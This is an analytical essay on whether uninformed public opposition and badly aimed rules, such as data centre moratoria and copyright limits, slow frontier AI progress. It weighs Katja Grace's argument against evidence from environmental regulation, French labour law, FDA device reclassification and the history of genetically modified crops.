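# Whether crude opposition and poorly targeted regulation slow AI progress

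## The claim, and what AI progress depends on

Much of the resistance to artificial intelligence comes from people who do not work on it. Towns refuse permits for data centres, the buildings full of computer chips that run AI systems. Artists campaign for copyright rules that would keep their pictures out of AI training, and legislators draft laws about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers in AI governance, who study how governments, companies and the public can steer the technology, disagree about whether such resistance delays powerful AI. One view is that resistance has to be well informed to achieve anything. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) contains a short argument for the opposite view.

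Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. She wrote for people who feared that advanced AI might destroy humanity but who, in her experience, dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She collected their reasons and argued against many of them. One was that regulators do not understand advanced AI (partly because it does not exist yet, so nobody does) and might therefore make the wrong rules and stick to them. Alarming the public might be no better, since people could have "inexacting worries that call for impotent solutions" and distract from the real disaster.

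In her reply, headed "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", she argues that people can slow a broad area of activity without understanding it, though they may well need to understand one particular thing to speed it up. She writes that "ignorant regulations do just fine at that every day", usually by accident, because botched rules ordinarily make a lot of things take longer than people hoped. She thinks social disapproval works the same way, since people don't have to know how genetic engineering works for their dislike to hold it back. She bases both claims on the general rule that breaking a thing takes less understanding than making it run well.

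Grace's conclusion is milder than the heading. She "tentatively" expects that broad efforts to slow things in the vicinity of AI will slow AI progress on net, even if those efforts are poorly aimed. She supports this guess with a rule of thumb and the example of genetic engineering, but no measurements. Because the claim is about broad efforts near AI, a narrow rule that missed AI entirely would not count against it. She also doesn't say how large the slowdown would be, so even a one-month delay would make the claim true. Elsewhere in the essay, she complains that people in this debate treat any slowdown that can't last forever as worthless, when real forces are usually finite.

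### What the terms cover

Crude opposition is public or political resistance to AI that does not rest on an understanding of how developers build AI or which parts of it are risky. A voter who wants to ban all "AI", from a phone's autocorrect to the largest systems in training, is a clear case. A town that bars a data centre over water use is a borderline one. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, makes a free-market case against such bans and thinks critics often overstate the water problem. He still grants that evaporative cooling can do serious local harm in a dry watershed, and that heavy use on the hottest day of the year can strain a system even when the annual total looks modest. The councillors may therefore understand their own interest and the local water supply well. Their vote may be sound water policy and still be poorly aimed as AI policy, and "crude"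 describes it only as AI policy.

Poorly targeted regulation is a rule whose scope does not match the activity or harm it is meant to address. A clear example is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would temporarily halt construction of the data centres it covers. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed it on 25 March 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Nat Purser, a technology policy advocate, examined the bill's wording in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* (2026). Besides sites for large-scale AI development, the bill covers any site that has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity and delivers 20 kilowatts or more to each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Ordinary cloud and business data centres can also meet those thresholds, so the bill would halt construction of some buildings meant for online banking or film streaming. Purser credits Sanders with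 a sincere concern about AI, shown in his conversations with researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Because a fairly well-briefed legislator can still propose a badly aimed rule, it helps to distinguish poorly targeted regulation from crude opposition.

Whether a rule is well targeted depends on its purpose, and supporters of the same rule often have different purposes. Copyright is a borderline case for this reason. A law requiring AI developers to get permission before training on an artist's work would suit the goal of protecting illustrators, but it seems poorly targeted as protection against dangerous AI. Matthew Barnett made roughly that complaint in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022), a reply to people who hoped to slow AI by allying with artists.

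"On net" means after subtracting whatever people do to bypass, offset or reverse the obstacle. If a lawsuit delays a computing site by ten months and the developer makes up seven of them by renting capacity elsewhere, the net delay is three months. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a case that is harder to judge, in which a data centre project met resistance in Memphis and then moved across the state line. The opponents stopped something in Memphis, but the move alone doesn't show whether they slowed AI at all. That depends on how long the move took and what else the developer did meanwhile.

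### Three things "slowing AI" can mean

Frontier progress is growth in what the most capable AI systems can do. Diffusion is the spread and use of systems that already exist. Danger is the chance of serious harm, up to the loss of human control that worries Grace. People use "slow AI down" to refer to all three, although each can change without the others.

If a company plans to finish a more capable model in January but a dispute over a power line delays it until July, frontier progress slows. Meanwhile, offices continue to adopt the company's current model, and the new model can do the same harm in July as it could have done in January. If a law instead bars hospitals and banks from using the company's products, diffusion slows, but the company still finishes the new model in January, and the model is just as hard to control. If the company instead removes material on growing pathogens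 from the training data, still finishes in January and sells to every customer it can find, one danger is reduced without slowing frontier progress or diffusion.

Advancing the state of the art and spreading existing capabilities are also separate in practice. Developers can train a small "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher", a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher, but it can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities. A freeze on the largest training projects would not stop that spread. Some danger might also remain, since criminals could use the cheaper models too.

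Even "frontier progress" is ambiguous, since it can mean the best model anyone has built or the best model somebody *could* build. Grace raised this herself in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She considered what would happen if the leading companies agreed not to build the next big model, at that time GPT-5. One worry she reported was that real progress depends on how much hardware exists and how cheap it is, in which case "you haven't actually slowed down the real AI progress at all", and outsiders can just no longer see it. She thought that slowing the consequences of AI while the underlying improvement carried on might even be worse than doing nothing. A postponed release is therefore weak evidence of delay, if delay means how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the obstacle.

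In the 2022 essay, Grace counted three kinds of change as slowing dangerous AI: a lower speed for the whole field, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some categories of work until researchers can be confident they are safe. Her argument about obstruction supports the first, but it gives no reason to expect that an ignorant rule would shift effort in a safe direction or halt the right category. Barnett made this point in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, arguing that badly aimed rules will slow the parts of AI that matter for safety only "by coincidence". This objection is compatible with Grace's claim about overall speed.

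### The inputs to frontier progress

An obstacle can delay frontier AI only if it makes an input that developers need more scarce. There are five main inputs, and ordinary politics can affect each one.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build, train and run AI systems. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, and that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of two and a half each year. A data centre moratorium would hinder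 the supply of compute, but not immediately, because the largest sites take about two years to build and a ban on new starts would leave existing sites running.

Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns, and algorithmic progress means improving them so that the same capability takes less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which agree fairly well that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every six to eight months. At that pace, a result that takes 100 units of compute today would need between 25 and 35 a year from now. The true rate may be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a tenfold or greater saving each year. Limits on publishing research would affect algorithmic progress, and Grace lists changes to the publishing system among the ways to slow AI down, but a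 town council has no obvious way to impose them.

AI progress also depends on data, the examples a model learns from. Copyright rules are the obvious obstacle to obtaining it, along with privacy law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies pre-training as the stage most exposed to policies on compute and data, because it uses so much of both.

The skilled people AI progress depends on include the researchers and engineers who design and run training, and the many workers who label and clean data. Visa limits would reduce the number of researchers and engineers, and rules on cross-border contracts would affect the data workers. Stigma could also reduce the supply of skilled people, without any law. Grace suggests that if many people came to think AI research was bad, fewer would go into it, including some who did not share the worry but wanted to avoid disapproval. Vague public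 dislike probably affects this input more directly than any other.

Money buys the other four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of possible routes beyond human-level AI, lists investment, along with data, hardware and energy, as a possible limit. An obstacle can reduce investment without forbidding anything, because investors who expect years of permit fights may ask for a higher return or put their money into something else.

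AI progress depends on five inputs, so an opponent who blocks one leaves four. Barnett made this point against the hope that any obstruction will work. He argued that compute, data and algorithms are separate avenues, and that to the extent a rule closes one, "the others will continue". A commenter on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* replied that any rule that makes risky research harder or less profitable will slow it, whatever its authors intended. Both can be right, since progress can continue at a slower pace.

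How much a limit on one input slows AI progress depends on whether the inputs are separate, and recent research suggests that compute and algorithms are not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind most current models, and they later found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes help little in small training projects and a great deal in huge ones, so part of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas may be a by-product of growing compute. If so, limiting compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. The estimate relies on extrapolation and varies with how the older networks are measured, so the direction of the finding is more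 reliable than the number.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also traces advances at the frontier mainly to larger amounts of training compute. It finds that better methods have their largest effects below the frontier, where they make existing capabilities cheaper. Obstacles to compute should therefore most affect frontier progress, while obstacles to better methods should most affect diffusion, meaning the price and spread of existing capabilities. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, since early 2025, more of the gains have come from further training after the initial pre-training stage and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. These techniques still use compute, but a rule that restricted only giant pre-training runs would miss them.

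### A question of fact

Grace distinguished the factual question of whether an obstacle delays frontier AI from the question of whether the delay would be good. She thought a little extra time could be worth a lot, but wrote that she could go either way on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI is a good idea, and tentatively answered yes.

People who oppose slowing AI disagree about whether blunt measures would slow it. Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *The problem with pausing data centers*, oppose any slowdown and are sure a blunt one would work: "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." Depp opposes moratoria just as firmly but expects that a blocked facility "simply goes elsewhere". By 2025, Barnett had come to favor acceleration. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, want to hasten the automation of all work and hold that barriers "only delay the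 inevitable". They mean this as a dismissal, but it concedes that barriers cause delay, which is all Grace's narrow claim requires.

People who fear AI are also divided. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* (2026) is by someone who takes the risk of human extinction seriously and wants an international treaty against superintelligence. The post predicts that even a year-long halt to data centre construction might delay frontier capabilities by only "a matter of months", and that the politics could turn out badly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) wants societies to be able to hold AI back when safety requires it, but worries that clumsy attempts will cause a backlash without making AI safer. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

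People may even tend to expect the opposite of what they hope for. In Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, one speaker observes that effective altruists, who worry a lot about the risks of new technology, tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while enthusiasts in the "progress studies" community see it as fragile and in constant need of protection. Some people hold both beliefs. Grace told Hear This Idea that those who say AI is impossible to stop because it is so valuable are often the same people who complain about how much valuable work the FDA, the American drug regulator, holds up over minor concerns.

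## Why hindering might need less understanding than helping

Grace makes her argument about obstruction in a few paragraphs and leaves some of the steps implicit. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. A complex activity has many more ways to fail than to work.
2. Interference by people who do not understand the activity therefore usually hinders it.
3. AI development is complex, and outsiders can interfere with it.
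4. The people whom the interference hinders do not fully make up for it.

If all of these hold, crude obstruction slows AI progress on net. Grace defends the first two by saying that "there are many more ways for a thing to be dysfunctional than functional". She says less about the others. The last one is implied by the words "on net", and a critic could accept all the others but deny it, and so reject the conclusion.

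### A car and a town

Grace gives a car, a country and a conversation as examples of things that are easier to mess up than to run well. To see why this is true of something like a car, suppose a machine has ten two-way switches and runs in only one of their 1,024 possible settings. Flipping any switch while the machine is running will stop it. If one switch is wrong, a random flip has a one in ten chance of fixing the machine, and if two are wrong, no single flip can fix it.

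The count assumes that the machine was running as well as it could and that it stays broken once broken. Both assumptions are reasonable for a car. They are less reasonable for a company, because it may have been doing things badly before anyone interfered, and its staff will look for a way around whatever blocks them.

To see how much rerouting matters, suppose only one of a town's twenty streets leads to the factory. The council doesn't know where the factory is and closes four streets at random for thirty days. It has a one in five chance of closing the factory's street, which would stop deliveries for all thirty days, so the average delay is six days.

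In a second town, all twenty streets lead to the factory. The fastest takes a lorry twenty minutes, and each of the others takes a minute longer than the one before. The council again closes four at random. Drivers always have sixteen streets left, and the fastest is still open four times out of five. When it isn't, they usually lose only a minute by taking the next. On average the closures add about a quarter of a minute to each trip, so the factory loses roughly 1 percent of its deliveries, or about a third of a day's deliveries over thirty days.

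Both councils know equally little, but the first causes about eighteen times as much delay as the second because the towns have different street plans. Even in the second town, drivers lose some time. They were already using the fastest street, so any forced change could only slow them down or make no difference. People who have already picked their best option do not gain when somebody takes it away, which is probably the best general reason to expect crude obstruction to have *some* slowing effect.

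Having many routes protects a firm from obstruction only if those routes have room for more traffic. Suppose the factory can sell everything it makes and already fills all twenty streets with lorries. Closing four streets then cuts deliveries by a fifth, so over thirty days the factory loses six days' worth. This loss is certain, and it equals the average loss in the town with one route, where the outcome depended on chance.

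This matters for Barnett's objection that if a rule closes one avenue of AI progress, the others will continue. Developers can recover the lost progress only if they get more out of the other avenues than before. A company with idle chips in another state can do that easily. A company that already rents every chip it can find, like the factory with the full streets, has no spare capacity to use.

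### When a rule helps

The Porter hypothesis, a well-known economic theory, also challenges the claim that uninformed interference usually hinders. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that strict environmental standards, if properly designed, can prompt innovations that offset some of the cost of complying, or even more than all of it.

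Porter and van der Linde's argument starts by denying that firms have already picked their best option, as economists often assume. They thought firms missed many profitable opportunities because managers have limited attention and poor information. One of their examples is Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which companies promised the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would look closely at their electricity use. Nearly 80 percent of the reported lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies made them only after joining.

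A binding rule can have the same effect. It can alert managers to waste they hadn't noticed and put pressure on an organisation that would otherwise stagnate. It can also make an investment less risky, because competitors have to make it too. Raytheon, an electronics and defence company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought a complete replacement was impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent that cost less to run and improved the average quality of the boards.

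Abiri (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that unclear liability paralyses companies, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. For example, a hospital that doesn't know who will pay when an AI system misreads a scan may not buy one until a law settles the question. That law would speed up diffusion, and the extra sales might help pay for frontier progress.

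But these arguments are about good rules. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to set goals and let industry choose the method, to encourage continuous improvement rather than lock in one technology, and to leave as little uncertainty as possible. They thought American environmental law often failed these tests and so deterred innovation or made it impossible. They also rejected the idea that any strict rule will do, calling it a caricature of their view. Someone who doesn't understand an industry would meet their conditions only by luck, and lawsuits, surprise permit refusals and half-drafted bans create the uncertainty that both they and Abiri blame for paralysis. So the Porter hypothesis, as Porter and van der Linde stated it, is mostly compatible with Grace.

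Policies can sometimes help by accident, though. In a well-known pair of studies, Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found that stronger protection against dismissal went with more innovation, both across four rich countries and across American states. Their explanation is that employees put more into new ideas when their employer can't take the rewards by threatening to fire them. Protecting jobs is not an obvious way to increase innovation. Another team used the same differences between states and found lower productivity and employment, so the evidence is mixed, but the premise does need the word "usually".

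The evidence for the Porter hypothesis is patchy even for good rules. Porter and van der Linde relied mainly on case studies, and critics replied that these were exceptions. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises the reply by Karen Palmer and two other economists, who pointed out that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, while the estimated savings from it were below $2 billion.

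*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates, from 103 publications, of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. The estimates pointed in both directions, and the most likely result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms and industries. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased *green* innovation. This result is more favorable to the hypothesis, but narrower. Companies can be expected to invent ways to pollute less when a government makes pollution expensive, and they may have taken engineers off other work to do it. Similarly, a law requiring labels on AI-generated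 pictures would probably produce better labelling methods, but that would be little evidence about the pace of frontier AI.

The environmental record also gives Grace's side reason for caution. Porter and van der Linde considered American environmental rules badly made, yet they cite a survey of more than 100 studies that found little evidence that these rules had done large harm to competitiveness. Competitiveness is not the same as the pace of innovation, and the burden was modest. Outside a few heavily polluting sectors, pollution control made up about 3 percent of companies' capital spending in 1991. Even so, an industry can apparently operate under badly made rules for decades without becoming much less competitive.

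### Two measurements of blunt rules

Better evidence comes from rules that take effect at a known threshold or date, because researchers can compare firms or products on either side. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies one such threshold in French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. The law is not aimed at research, so it would be a very poorly targeted way to slow innovation.

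The economists matched patents to the 1994 to 2007 tax records of 182,347 firms that began with 10 to 100 employees. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share of firms with patents dropped just below 50 employees. Above 50, it rose again with size, but less steeply.

Firms just below the line might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists ran a second test on about 20,000 manufacturers that exported. They looked at what happened when foreign demand grew for goods a firm already exported, which gave the firm a reason to expand that had nothing to do with French law. Across these firms, a 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They seem to have passed up chances to grow because growing would have taken them over the line.

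To estimate the total effect, Aghion and colleagues fitted a model of the economy to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on the profits of firms above the threshold, and they reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. The 5.7 percent estimate is much less certain than the dip below 50 employees. It ranges from 2.9 to 9.2 percent under reasonable changes to the assumption about how readily research spending turns into patents, and from about 1 to about 10 percent given the uncertainty in the estimated tax alone. For exporting manufacturers, which innovate more, the estimated reduction is around 15 percent.

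The study supports the idea that a rule can slow innovation even if nobody intends it to or understands how. To give a sense of scale, a 5.7 percent slowdown in frontier AI would make a year's progress take about three weeks longer, though nothing in the French data implies such a slowdown.

However, when Aghion and colleagues separated the most cited tenth of patents from the rest, they found the loss only among the less cited patents. A second measure, based on how unusual a patent's wording was for its field, gave broadly the same result. Their explanation is that a small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 isn't worth the new duties, but a breakthrough that doubles its size is, so a firm that innovates at all will aim for a breakthrough.

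If this carried over to AI, blunt rules might remove many minor improvements and leave the important ones alone, which would be bad for anyone hoping to delay dangerous capabilities. I don't expect it to carry over in general, because it depends on a cost that a big success easily outweighs.

A ban on the largest data centres has the opposite effect, because it most restricts the most ambitious projects. Even for labour law, the evidence is mixed. An earlier study comparing multinational companies' branches in different countries found that job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

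The other measurement concerns the removal of rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval before they can sell, and one industry survey put the average cost at $75 million. The same survey put the cost at $24 million for Class II devices, most of which need only be shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. Makers of Class I devices mostly just register. The FDA occasionally moves a type of device to a lower class, and companies find it hard to predict when.

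Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared twelve device types that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative with similar types whose class did not change. The two groups had followed similar trends before the moves. Afterwards, patents and new device submissions for the twelve rose by 140 to just over 300 percent, depending on the comparison group. He found no sign of spillovers onto similar devices, which suggests that inventors had not simply switched from those devices to the reclassified ones.

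The percentages are so large partly because the starting numbers were small, at about eight patents and one submission a year for each device type. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* gives the results as about 15 extra patents and 2.3 extra devices a year. Moving from Class II to Class I had weaker effects. Patents rose by 62 percent, but in Rogers's preferred comparison this could have been due to chance.

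Device approval is less crude than a panicked ban, since the FDA employs experts and its rules exist to protect patients. But the FDA itself decided that these devices no longer needed the stricter class, so the rules were broader than the danger justified. Removing them led to much more activity, which is good evidence that companies had not found a way around them. This evidence is limited because Rogers studied established products that the FDA already considered fairly safe, and because submissions measure what reaches the market, which is closer to diffusion than to frontier progress.

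### Whether AI is open to interference

The complexity of AI development doesn't make it fragile or give its opponents a way to affect it. A developer can copy software to another building overnight, and a rule against chatbots in schools may inconvenience thousands of teachers without affecting any training runs. Much crude opposition may therefore fail to slow AI progress.

Hindering might need less understanding partly because opponents can still reach what the software depends on, such as power, data and staff. Grace thinks, more generally, that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume, and that small obstacles often hold up valuable things. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around that time. In a smaller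 example from Grace's own work, ethics review and a European rule on deleting personal data accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort of a harmless survey. She admits that she may have misunderstood the data rule, but a confusing rule takes time to work through even if the reader gets it wrong.

The penicillin example is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. It shows that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years when nobody is trying hard to develop it. Several very rich companies are now trying extremely hard to build better AI, and they employ people to find sites, negotiate for electricity and fight lawsuits. Outsiders can interfere with these companies, but the companies are unusually well equipped to respond.

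### How much developers can recover

A formula separates the two questions. If an obstacle would cause a delay *D* with no reaction, and reactions recover a share *r* of it, the net delay is *D* × (1 − *r*). For the developer that made up seven months of a ten-month delay by renting capacity elsewhere, *r* was 0.7. If *r* is 1, there is no net delay, and if *r* is above 1, the obstacle speeds things up, as the ozone rule may have done for Raytheon's circuit boards.

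Grace's observation about breaking and building is a reason to think that *D* is above zero, but it isn't evidence about *r*. Schrager, an economist who dislikes data center moratoriums, illustrates the distinction in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*. She writes of New York's one-year moratorium that "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will", so control over the technology is largely an illusion. She also insists that friction reduces economic growth. Both statements can be true if moving to another state costs something but not much. In that case, *r* would be close to 1 for AI, and New York would still suffer a real loss.

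In both measurements above, firms made up for only part of what they lost because of the rules. French companies near the threshold bought more equipment and outsourced work to avoid hiring, but Aghion and colleagues regard these as imperfect substitutes for growth. They also found that these companies became more likely to patent automation when demand rose, so a law meant to strengthen workers' position led some inventors to work on replacing workers.

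Rogers's results suggest that how well a firm copes with an obstacle depends heavily on its experience. After the move from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions by roughly 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent. The experienced firms had evidently coped much better with the old rules, but a 50 percent rise still means that the stricter class had been holding their submissions about a third below what they would otherwise have been. The leading AI companies are probably more like the experienced firms than the beginners.

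None of this determines *r* for AI. The value will differ between a seed company facing a ban across a continent and a developer that has lost one permit in one county. It also depends on how others react as well as on the developer's own efforts, because a rival may take over the abandoned site, or a government may respond to local resistance by making the next permit easier to get. The fourth premise mentions only the people whom the obstacle hinders, but it has to cover everyone who reacts if it is to support a conclusion about the net effect.

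The argument depends mostly on that premise, which is a factual claim that has to be checked case by case. When a county refuses a permit, the councillors' ignorance of AI is poor evidence for or against a delay. It is more useful to know whether the developer had another site with a power connection ready, and whether it already planned to fill that site too.

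## Public opposition without expertise: genetically modified crops

Genetic engineering is Grace's main example of a technology that people have held back without understanding it. She adds that it may not be "optimally undermined yet" from its opponents' point of view. Genetically modified (GM) crops are a good test of the example because opposition to them was broad and often mistaken about the science. A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, used to ask people whether ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Around 2000, fewer than half knew that this was false.

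Other opponents were better informed. Some worried that weeds would become resistant to herbicides or that a few companies would control the seed supply, and neither worry depends on a mistake about biology.

### Europe stops approving

A 1990 law required companies to get permission before testing a GM plant outdoors in the European Union and again before selling it. New approvals for sale stopped in October 1998. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. No law ordered the halt, which Howse and Horn (2009) describe as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, and ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* dates the final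 ruling to September 2006. The panel found that the EU had in practice imposed a general moratorium, but by then the EU had been approving products again for about two years.

The stricter law took effect in October 2002, and further rules on food, feed and labelling followed in 2003. Since then, according to *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden*, a central European agency has assessed each plant, and an approval applies by default in every member country. A 2015 law let countries opt out of growing an approved crop, even for reasons unrelated to risk.

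Nine countries and the Belgian region of Flanders chose not to opt out of GM cultivation, but only Spain and Portugal grow any GM crops, according to Guerrero (2025) in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The only crop available to them is MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide. Spanish farmers have planted it since 1998, and Guerrero calls it obsolete. Spain had almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, about 95 percent of the EU's total GM area. The halt on approvals lasted between five and six years, but European farmers still have almost nothing new to plant more than twenty years after it ended.

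### Trials and companies leave

Developers have to test a GM plant in small outdoor trials before applying to sell it, so the number of trials is an early sign of what companies expect to bring to market. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) counts 264 notifications of new trials in 1997, 56 in 2002 and 111 in 2007. The number partially recovered after 2002 partly because new countries joined the EU. Notifications began falling again around 2010, and Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, found that they fell by 89 percent over eight years, to about ten a year by 2018.

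American notifications peaked at 1,141 in 2002 and were still at 867 in 2007. The American and European figures are not directly comparable, because the American system required a notification every year, while a European notification could cover several years. But American trials were near their peak when European ones collapsed, so a general loss of interest in the technology can't explain the European fall.

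*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) attributes a 76 percent drop in trials between 1998 and 2001 mainly to the moratorium. The moratorium blocked sales but left trials legal, so companies were apparently giving up on plants they no longer expected to sell. A survey from the time supports this. Two-thirds of large companies had cancelled at least one GM research project, according to a *Nature Biotechnology* story reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. The top three reasons companies and research institutions gave for cancelling were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market.

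The burden fell more heavily on universities and public institutes than on large companies. Between 2003 and 2007, large companies' share of European trial notifications rose from around 35 percent to almost 80 percent, while the share from universities and public institutes fell from about half to 15 percent. The European Commission review suggests several possible causes, including the costs of paperwork and vandalism, which small organisations can less easily afford. It also suggests that academics may have lost interest as the technique became routine. Rogers found a similar pattern in medical devices, where the most experienced firms coped best with strict rules.

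Some large companies moved operations out of Europe. In January 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians (DW, *Giving in?*, 2012). It kept research sites in Ghent and Berlin but halted work on every product meant only for European fields, including three potatoes for industrial starch and one that resisted late blight, a serious potato disease (Spudman, *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development*, 2012). A year later, it stopped seeking European approval for its potatoes and expanded its research on fungal resistance to include maize (BASF, 2013).

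Relocation therefore saved only some projects. The share of a delay that developers recover, *r*, was probably close to 1 for traits that BASF could sell to American farmers. It was close to zero for a potato that only European farmers were going to plant.

### What the rest of the world planted

In 2002, while Europe's halt was still in force, farmers worldwide grew GM crops on 58.7 million hectares. By 2025 the area had reached a record 216 million hectares, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The EU's share was about 0.03 percent. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada together had about 85 percent of the world's GM area in 2024. China's area grew by 79 percent in 2025.

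The total might have grown faster without European opposition, but the main markets had limited room for faster growth. By 2017, GM varieties made up between 93 and nearly 100 percent of the main eligible crops in the five largest growing countries, according to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*.

Europe also continued to import GM crops that it would not grow. Ichim notes that by 2018 the EU had granted 99 approvals for GM food and 100 for animal feed, but only three for cultivation. Spain imports large quantities of GM soya from the Americas for its livestock. Most Spanish food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients from their products to avoid labelling them. Spanish shoppers seldom see a GM label, but they may well buy pork from pigs that ate GM soya.

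Soya, maize, cotton and canola cover almost all of the world's GM area. These crops are usually modified to tolerate a herbicide or resist insects, and much of the harvest becomes animal feed, fibre, fuel or processed oil. Progress has been much slower with crops that people eat more directly. Exceptions include GM wheat in Argentina and GM cowpea, which Ghana introduced in 2025.

Public dislike is one plausible reason for the difference, since shoppers can avoid a modified tomato more easily than meat from a pig raised on modified feed, but it is probably not the only one. Lheureux and Menrad separated traits that help the farmer from traits that change the product, such as better nutrition or different starch. Product traits made up only 18 percent of the traits in European trials from 1991 to 2001. Their share was already falling before the moratorium, and it fell in the United States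 too. Lheureux and Menrad point to technical difficulties and the cost of keeping a special harvest separate from the ordinary one.

Plants that produce medicines are a clearer case of unintended obstruction. European developers gave notice of only 16 trials of such plants between 1991 and 2001, while the US government issued 198 permits between 1991 and mid-2002. European laboratories were interested, with 11 percent of their GM plant projects involving health-related compounds, but few of those projects reached field trials. Surveys at the time found that Europeans strongly supported medical uses of biotechnology. Opposition to GM food seems to have helped create conditions that also discouraged medical work the opponents would have welcomed.

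### Golden Rice

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who led the university research, published the first version in 2000. More than 25 years later, hardly anyone eats it, and supporters of GM crops often blame activists and regulators.

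Much of the early delay to Golden Rice was scientific. The first version contained at most 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related compounds per gram of rice, too little to help much. In 2005, researchers at the seed company Syngenta reported a version with up to 37 micrograms. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led this work, reported that its main candidate had yielded less than comparable local rice in Philippine trials. The institute switched to a candidate with the new genes at a different place in the plant's DNA. Protesters had destroyed one trial plot in 2013, but that doesn't explain the lower yields in the others.

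Regulation and opposition account for more of the later delay. The developers applied for Philippine approval in 2017, and the government issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, so PhilRice, the public institute that held it, had to stop. The petitioners included Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists. The court upheld the main part of its ruling that August, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects, the Inquirer reported. No new food could easily meet that standard. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025).

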